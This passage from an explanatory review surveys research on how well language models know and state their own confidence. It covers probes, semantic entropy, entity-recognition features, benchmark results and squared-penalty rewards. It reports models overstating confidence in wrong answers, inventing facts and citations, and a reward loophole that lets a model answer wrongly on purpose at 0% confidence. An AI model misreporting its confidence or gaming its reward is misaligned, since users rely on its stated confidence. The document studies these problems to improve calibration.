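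Longer texts take more work, because two biographies of the same person may mention different things. For short biographies of 21 people by GPT-4, the program split the text into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer and generated three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy again ranked true claims above false ones better than a version of P(True) did. But if a user discarded more than about a fifth of the claims, the ones kept using P(True) were slightly more accurate.

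### Probes

As a network processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a new list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such list, h, and outputs a probability that a statement or answer is correct. The usual form is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples labelled right or wrong. The weights pick out one direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. This takes almost no computation and needs no repeated answers.

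Probes can score well on material like their training examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), every probe on the open model Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC above 0.95 in the domain it was trained on. A high score in one domain is weak evidence that a probe will work in others, because it can learn any property that happens to separate the right and wrong examples in its training data.

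*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. On negated versions of such statements, however, the AUROC of probes from layers 4 to 10 fell to about 0, which means the probes rated the false statements above the true ones. Plausibly, these early layers register whether a place and a country belong together, and the word "not" has little effect on this. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

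A truthfulness probe can also miss errors that matter to students, such as invented references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applied a general truthfulness probe to references a model had written, some real and some invented. Its AUROC was 0.434, slightly worse than chance (0.5). A probe trained on citations did separate real references from invented ones. An estimate of each question's difficulty reached at most 0.522. The model's activations therefore contained information about which references were invented, but in a form the general probe did not detect.

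*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) explains that the directions separating right from wrong answers on different tasks are nearly at right angles, so a probe that measures position along one gives almost no information about position along another. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites evidence that the direction for accuracy is also nearly at right angles to the direction behind the confidence a model states in words. A model could therefore state high confidence even when a probe detects signs of error.

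Training a probe on more domains helps it work across them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on one special category of lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the domains did well on each. That doesn't guarantee success on a domain left out of training. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging, and tests whether removing misleading differences between the answers in a single training set improves it.

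A probe can also read the activations before the model has written anything. It then estimates how often the model would get the question right, which is the quantity P(IK) was trained on. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate this from the chance that one particular answer is right. If the model succeeds on a question with probability μ and the probe outputs s, the average squared error against individual answers is

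$$(s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

If a model answers a question correctly half the time, even a perfect estimate of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25 when predicting whether a given answer is right. No signal based on the question alone can remove this error, because it comes from the random draw of the answer. A probe that uses only the question is more useful for deciding when to search or make more attempts than for judging a single answer. On 500 maths problems, a probe on Qwen3-8B predicted the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts with a mean squared error of 0.013. A prediction based on whether one sampled answer was actually right had an error of 0.154.

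### Familiar names and invented answers

A probe can show that activations contain information about correctness, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and observe what the model then writes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The "unknown" direction was active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

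Adding the "unknown" direction to the activations made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made the model invent an answer to the question about Wilson Brown, which it had declined to answer when unaltered. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

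The "unknown" direction also reduced attention to the name in the later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it. Since the directions came from the model before its chat training, post-training seems to have put an existing distinction to a new use.

The model didn't report this information reliably. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues found another direction, active just before the answer, that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same direction responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation".

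Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. Some internal features (directions the researchers could link to a recognisable concept) promote "I can't answer" and appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress these default features. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but gave an apology when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

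The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they reduced the activity of the "can't answer" features. Once the model had begun an answer, a well-known paper from his field was a plausible continuation. Suppressing the "known answer" features eventually made the model decline to answer. It declined without any suppression when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

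If other models work this way, an obscure question about a famous person is riskier than one about a stranger. The evidence for the full mechanism is partial, though. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to make large changes to the activations, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

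### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A confidence signal can have a high AUROC without reflecting what a particular model has learned. Obscure questions are hard for almost every model, so a signal that tracked only obscurity would still rank many right answers above wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how difficult a question is. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right: 0.463 against 0.408 for model A, and 0.477 against 0.409 for model B. A pure measure of difficulty would have been higher on the same set of questions for both models, so P(IK) contained information about the individual model. But the gaps were only 5 to 7 percentage points. When they trained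 predictors of B's success, starting from A worked almost as well as starting from B, with AUROCs of 0.846 and 0.872.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, studied three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. To measure agreement, they grouped candidate answers by meaning and used the total probability of the leading group as the confidence. This measure had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on trivia and quiz-show questions, considerably better than the results from 2024.

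They then attached an earlier checkpoint's confidence figures to the answers of later checkpoints. The copied figures contain no information about what the model had learned since, but they still scored 0.83 to 0.85 on trivia. Most of the signal's advantage over chance therefore came from what the checkpoints had in common, such as which questions are easy.

For a stricter test, Wang and colleagues kept only questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. On these questions, the AUROC of agreement fell to 0.73–0.82. Even these figures overstate how well agreement tracks correctness, because later checkpoints are right more often, and always trusting the later one scored 0.63–0.78. When they gave equal weight to questions the model had learned to answer correctly and questions it had started getting wrong, the right answer had the higher confidence in roughly 63% to 68% of cases,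 which suggests that confidence follows changes in what a model has learned only loosely.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tested three commercial models from late 2025. They asked a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, whether the model knew the answer. Their measure, d′, compares how often the model says "yes" on questions it gets right (the hit rate) with how often it says "yes" on questions it gets wrong (the false alarm rate):

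$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 means performance is at chance. The hit and false alarm rates in the table follow from the percentages Park and colleagues publish.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
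| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

Gemini's "yes" or "no" matched its actual result on 90.7% of the questions, less than the 92.7% it would have matched by saying "yes" every time. Under the usual assumption of two equally wide bell curves, a d′ of 0.95 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. On this test, much newer models were only moderately good at separating what they could answer from what they couldn't.

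Training can improve this. Park and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each one on its answers and on its "yes" or "no", and moved the model's parameters towards those of the better copies. Across five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, d′ rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. To check whether familiarity alone explained the improvement, they taught a model invented facts, then gave it the same training using only real trivia. Its "yes" and "no" answers about the invented facts also improved.

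### When a model learns new facts

Developers often update a model after its main training, and a signal that worked before the update may stop working. Fu and colleagues study this problem using what they call "feeling of knowing", a term psychologists use for the sense that one could recall an answer. Here the term refers only to a score. The model is asked whether it can answer a question correctly, and the score is the probability it gives to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

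To find which layers produce this judgement, they scrambled the part of the question that names its subject, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, restoring activations about two thirds of the way through the network did the most to bring the judgement back. Earlier research had placed the recall of facts about one third of the way through. Training that adds facts could therefore leave the judgement in later layers out of date.

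Training Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions with their answers raised its accuracy on those questions from 68% to 87%, but lowered its accuracy on 1,000 other questions from 67% to 55%. On those other questions, the AUROC of the model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it could answer fell from 0.688 to 0.519, almost chance, because it now said yes to nearly every question. Older signals also ended near chance. The AUROC of the answer's probability fell from 0.730 to 0.541, and that of semantic entropy was 0.526 after training.

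Training on facts lowered the AUROC in six of the seven models compared, by 0.016 to 0.220, and left it almost unchanged in the seventh. Not all learning has this effect, since agreement's overall scores stayed high across the pretraining checkpoints that Wang and colleagues tested. A likely explanation for the drop is that thousands of short questions, each followed by a definite answer, teach a model to answer in that style whether or not it has learned the fact.

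Fu and colleagues largely avoided the problem by changing the training method. They had the model write its own responses, corrected only the wrong part of each, and saved copies of the model during training. They then trained a separate set of parameters to predict which questions each copy could answer, and finally trained the judgement and the response together. Accuracy on the 1,000 other questions rose slightly to 69%, and the AUROC reached 0.809. The best existing method scored 0.810 on the original model, so the benefit of the new method is that it preserves the signal when the model is updated.

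The judgement also had to be relearned after each update. Over three successive updates, the score of a version trained only after the first fell from 0.798 to 0.754, while that of a version Fu and colleagues retrained after every update stayed near 0.80.

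## How accurate a model's stated confidence is

A student can ask a chatbot how sure it is of an answer, and researchers measure stated confidence in much the same way. They often ask the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. They may instead ask for a number from 0 to 100, a choice among labelled levels of confidence, or a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question. The method works on any model, including commercial ones whose activations and token probabilities outsiders can't see.

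A model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates the answer. If it writes "Paris" and then "0.95", the 0.95 is not copied from the probability it assigned to "Paris". Patterns the model learned from people's writing and from post-training influence the number, and the network's internal signals may too.

One such habit is rounding to multiples of 5%. On one of their tests, Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from chat models were multiples of 5%. The share was 61.1% for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

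### Eleven models and six question sets

Michael and colleagues registered their study plan in advance, then gave six tests to five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4) and six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). In one test, HaluEval, the models rated answers supplied to them. The others covered true-or-false trivia, school science, SAT reading questions, logic questions from the LSAT (the American law school entrance exam) and life expectancy.

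Across all six, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points. They were overconfident on HaluEval and on the LSAT questions, where they got only 58.6% right, but all except the smallest Llama were underconfident on science and SAT reading, which were easy for them.

Psychologists have long observed this hard-easy effect in people. A simple explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does. Accuracy falls further than confidence when questions get harder, which produces overconfidence, and rises further when they get easier, which produces underconfidence. The 9-point average therefore depends on the mix of questions, and would probably have been larger with a harder mix.

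Trivia and logic questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and the age they have already reached, and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. For a guess g, a margin of r years and a person who has reached a given age, it is

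$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Unlike a trivia answer, which is simply right or wrong, each guess has a known chance of success to compare with the stated one.

At a margin of 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. At 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by only 46 points between these margins, while the true chance rose by 82.

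| | True chance | Stated confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (average) | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Chat models (average) | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (lowest ECE) | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (highest ECE) | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |

The slope in the last column is how much overconfidence rises for each point that the best achievable chance falls. A slope near 0 means that stated confidence falls about as much as that chance does, and a slope near 1 means that stated confidence hardly changes. Claude Haiku 3, for example, stated roughly 80% whether the margin was 1 year or 20.

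All the models but one guessed ages about equally well, close to the maximum possible accuracy of 56.8%. The reasoning models were better at judging their guesses. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Reasoning may not fully explain this difference, because the two groups also differ in size, age and training.

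The study's data-cleaning rules may have affected the results. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered in a usable format, which left 86 of the 230 LSAT questions. They also dropped 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because they had not planned how to score such replies. The results therefore leave out some of the models' clearest expressions of doubt.

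### Newer models

These eleven models date from 2024 and 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them newer, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter have answers that no model could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The rest cover mathematics, objects moving in space and the exact wording of well-known books. The main measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence gets 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

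Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103. Opus was slightly underconfident in all four categories. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, with 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent model that gave nearly all of its answers a confidence near 25% or above 80%. Newer models are therefore not always better calibrated, although the larger model in each generation did better than the smaller ones.

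Three of the entries were GPT-5 at different effort settings, which also allowed a cleaner test of the effect of reasoning. The score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting but was 0.121 at high effort, so more reasoning seems to help only up to a point.

One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, got a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of answers right, so stating 82.7% confidence every time would have scored about 0.143, and its actual confidence figures improved on that by 0.04. The volunteer got 70.5% right, so stating 70.5% every time would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's actual figures improved on that by 0.10, more than twice as much. One person is weak evidence about people in general, but the comparison suggests that the best models'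 scores owed much to their accuracy.

In a more recent and less encouraging test, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers to research-style questions from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost every answer at least 90. In the basic version of the test, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were correct. In a version with the evidence buried, the model got 26 of 123 answers wrong and had rated 22 of those 26 at least 90. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of ratings.

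On *ConfidenceBench*, a quarter of the questions obviously warranted doubt, and the best models expressed it. The second test seems closer to what students encounter, since its questions looked answerable and GPT-5.6 Sol usually got them right. But the model's stated confidence did little to indicate which of its answers were wrong.

### Confidence and commitment

If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should predict correctness better than it predicts anything else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this at Google DeepMind. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing what would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". For each confidence signal, the measure was

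$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{commitment}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term is the chance that an answer the model later committed to had higher confidence than one it withheld. The second is the usual AUROC.

Four models without extended reasoning answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. Their stated numerical confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The probability of the chosen option's token was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. One model, Gemma 4, stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one set. Across all 46 combinations of model, question set and wording, which also included four reasoning models, stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness by 0.16 on average. For token probability, the average gap was close to zero.

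Stated confidence could predict a model's decision to answer better than it predicts correctness simply because it is a noisy estimate of correctness. For example, if a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, its estimate would predict the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever token probability could account for and examined the remainder. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict nothing. It still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

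This argument holds only if token probability captures most of the model's evidence about correctness. That is a reasonable assumption for the first four models but a weaker one for reasoning models, whose token probabilities predicted correctness less well than their stated confidence did in four of seven comparisons. Activations provide separate support for the argument. In Gemma 4, a probe applied just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

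*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, in four models, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than adjusted token probabilities did. But stated confidence helped predict which questions the models would decline to answer, beyond what those probabilities predicted.

Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so a model's willingness to give an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. But a stated confidence of 95% is better evidence that the model would stand by its answer than that 95 in 100 such answers are right. A student who asks "Are you sure?" and gets a percentage therefore learns less about whether the answer is right than the percentage implies.

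### How measurement changes the result

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. Michael and colleagues found that the two had similar calibration errors in three models, with stated confidence slightly ahead, but token probability was clearly better at ranking answers in the first four models Kumaran tested. The results differ partly because calibration and ranking are different properties, and partly because of when token probability is measured. If a model's written reasoning already contains "the answer should be C", the token "C" will then get a high probability whether or not C is right.

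Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, examined how much the probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text that comes before the answer. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings. In each, they varied the preceding text but did not change the model's answer, its stated confidence or whether the answer was marked right or wrong. The preceding texts included the bare question and the full prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability.

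| Signal | Average level | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | unchanged | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probability did in one context and worse in the other, even though the answers and stated figures were the same in both. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 settings by AUROC, counting only clear cases, and in 8 by ECE. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction. Moving the label "Answer:" within the prompt made little difference.

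The marking rule also affects this comparison. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, instead of accepting any answer that contained it, the difference in ECE between the two signals changed by 0.181 on average after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the full prompt.

Stated confidence also responds to details unrelated to whether an answer is true. In another test, Kim and Kang inserted an answer and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. The models gave one accepted form of a right answer 11 points more than another. They gave a right answer only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. These models were small, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Kim and Kang included larger ones only in the comparison of contexts.

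Simple marking faults can make a model look badly overconfident. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.726 for Kimi K2 and compare the model to incompetent people who overrate themselves. But Kimi K2 got only 6.6% right on a four-choice test where blind guessing gets 25%, which suggests that the marking program misread its answers. The paper also gives an impossible standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation for the reported average of 86.0 is √(86 × 14), or 34.7. Given these problems, the ECE of 0.726 is not good evidence of how well Kimi K2 judges its own accuracy.

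### Forecasts before an attempt

A model's forecast of whether it can solve a problem would help a student decide beforehand whether to give it that problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

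A second experiment added a cost for failure. The model received nine offers of paid work in a row and could accept or decline each. It earned a dollar if it completed an accepted task and lost a dollar if it failed. An offer with a probability p of success was therefore worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, and accepting made sense only if p was above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so a model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its successes perfectly would average 50 cents per offer.

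The models saw the results of their earlier attempts, but not all of them adjusted. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth offer, and its earnings rose. It became more cautious overall without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. Every model's average forecast of success stayed above 50%, even after repeated failures. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence.

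In the third experiment, models worked on 499 longer repairs to real software and estimated their chance of eventual success after every step. As the work advanced, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. This differs from the LifeEval result, perhaps because judging unfinished software is harder than reasoning about a known distribution of ages. The first two experiments can't show whether reasoning improves forecasts, because Barkan and colleagues had to switch it off to stop models from solving the task before making the forecast.

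Training can improve such forecasts. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had open models choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. To find the right choice for each problem, they let the model try it five times. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if the model succeeded at least once, but required three successes for multiple-choice science questions, where guessing is easier.

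The researchers compared two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model imitated the correct choice. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its own reasons and a choice, and received +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. Because training might alter what a model can solve, they retested its problem-solving afterwards. The table gives the mathematics results as macro F1 scores, which average how well the model handles the two choices and reach 1 when every choice is right. The figures in brackets show how much of its original problem-solving performance the model kept.

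| Model | Before training | Imitating choices | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 (10.5%) | 0.80 (98.8%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 (84.3%) | 0.75 (100.9%) |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 (3.0%) | 0.89 (100.8%) |

Two of these models lost nearly all their ability to do mathematics when trained to imitate choices given without reasons. Adding written reasons to the examples reduced the loss, but reinforcement learning preserved the ability best. For Qwen3-4B, the trained forecast scored 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 from checking whether five full answers agreed, and took far less computation. The gains were smaller in science, where Qwen3-14B rose only from 0.45 to 0.57. Imitation with written reasons did slightly better there, at 0.61.

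### How post-training affects calibration

Evidence from GPT-4 and Anthropic's 2022 models suggested that post-training distorts token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that training six recent open models to follow instructions also made their calibration worse, using three measures of confidence. The usual chat format made it worse still, partly because models are more confident in answers that appear as their own.

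Different stages of post-training may contribute to overconfidence. If the people who rank responses prefer an assured tone, as Michael and colleagues suggest, models will learn to sound assured. Rewarding models for answers that are checked and found correct encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong test scores do. These rewards also don't depend on stated confidence, so they don't discourage a model from writing "100%" every time.

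In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Calibration improved only because more answers were right. The ECE of 0.37 matches the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model had stated 100% confidence in every answer, and the AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with that. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

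### Why a squared penalty favours honest figures

The remedy is to include stated confidence in the reward. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared difference between the two:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The squared difference is (1 − q)² when it is right and q² when it is wrong, so the average penalty is

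$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model can't change the last term by stating a different figure. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the average penalty is smallest when the model honestly states p. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.

Squaring the difference between q and z is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference, its average would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p). When p is above 0.5, this average falls as q rises, so the best reply would always be 100%. With p at 0.7, the average penalty would be 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.42 for stating the honest 70%.

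The reward must also favour good answers, because a penalty on confidence alone has a loophole. A model could give an answer it was sure was wrong, state 0% and avoid any penalty. Adding z closes it. The average reward is p minus the average penalty, which comes to

$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If a model honestly states the probability p that its answer is right, its expected score is p², which grows with p. A deliberately wrong answer earns 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

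The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining also favours honest figures, but it fails this second test. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which would score 0.

The same reward follows from the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, in which a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) at a confidence threshold t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the rule over all thresholds. To see how, multiply the rule by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the model answers whenever its confidence q exceeds t, it earns on average

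$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\int_0^q t\,dt = -\tfrac{1}{2}q^2 \ \text{ if wrong}$$

Doubling these gives the values of R, which are 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Training with this reward therefore prepares a model for users with every tolerance of error, and no user has to specify theirs.

One drawback is that a right answer with 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on training models that use tools, warns that this overlap may make the outcome of training depend on the mix of questions. One of its remedies multiplies the penalty by one third, so a right answer always earns at least two thirds of a point.

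### Training with the penalty

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on 20,000 of the multi-paragraph questions. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence. During training, the model answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and stated its confidence.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
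|---|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of question** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Reward with squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| **Six unfamiliar sets** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with squared penalty | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the penalty almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. The model trained with the penalty had an ECE of only 0.09 even without the analysis, whereas the conventionally trained model still had an ECE of 0.34 when asked for one.

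On unfamiliar subjects, including trivia, science and mathematics, the error was seven times as large as on the training task, but about half what it had been before training. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A second model, trained on mathematics, had an expected calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. A student therefore can't assume that a model's stated confidence will be as accurate in history as in algebra.

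The AUROC was modest even on familiar questions, at 0.69. The conventionally trained model's token probabilities scored 0.72, although they were very poorly calibrated. The penalty improved the calibration of the stated confidence much more than it improved how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three recent open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. They explain that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so a model that rarely writes "30%" gets few chances to learn when that figure would be right.

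Their mathematics makes this precise. Let π_i be the probability that the model writes confidence value i, u_i the average reward for writing it and J the average reward over all values. One step of training changes the score behind value i in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose a model states 95% with probability 0.98 and 30% with probability 0.01. Even if 30% would earn much more, the factor of 0.01 makes its change tiny. The change for 95% is also small, because 95% dominates the average, J, so its u_i is nearly equal to J.

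When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the squared penalty, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model shifted its stated confidence between a few high values until the average was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower, so the hard-easy effect remained after training. AUROC did rise in the 2025 experiment by Damani and colleagues, perhaps because they started from a model that had not yet been through post-training.

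The proposed fix is to start with a round of supervised training that gets the model used to the whole range of confidence figures. For each problem, the researchers sample 50 answers. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the answer's own mark, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. The training data contain equal numbers of answers at every target value. The model learns low confidence from the wrong answers without learning to copy their reasoning.

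Wang and colleagues tested this preparation with five reward methods on 16 sets of questions in mathematics and general reasoning. It improved both calibration and discrimination for all five methods, while accuracy stayed about the same. Like the 2025 experiment, these tests mainly used a model with about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the assistants most students use.

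## Whether a model can check its own answers

A user can ask a model to check its answer and correct any mistakes, instead of asking for a percentage. This helps only if the model is better at verifying an answer than at producing one, which there is good reason to expect for some questions but not for others.

### When checking is easier than answering

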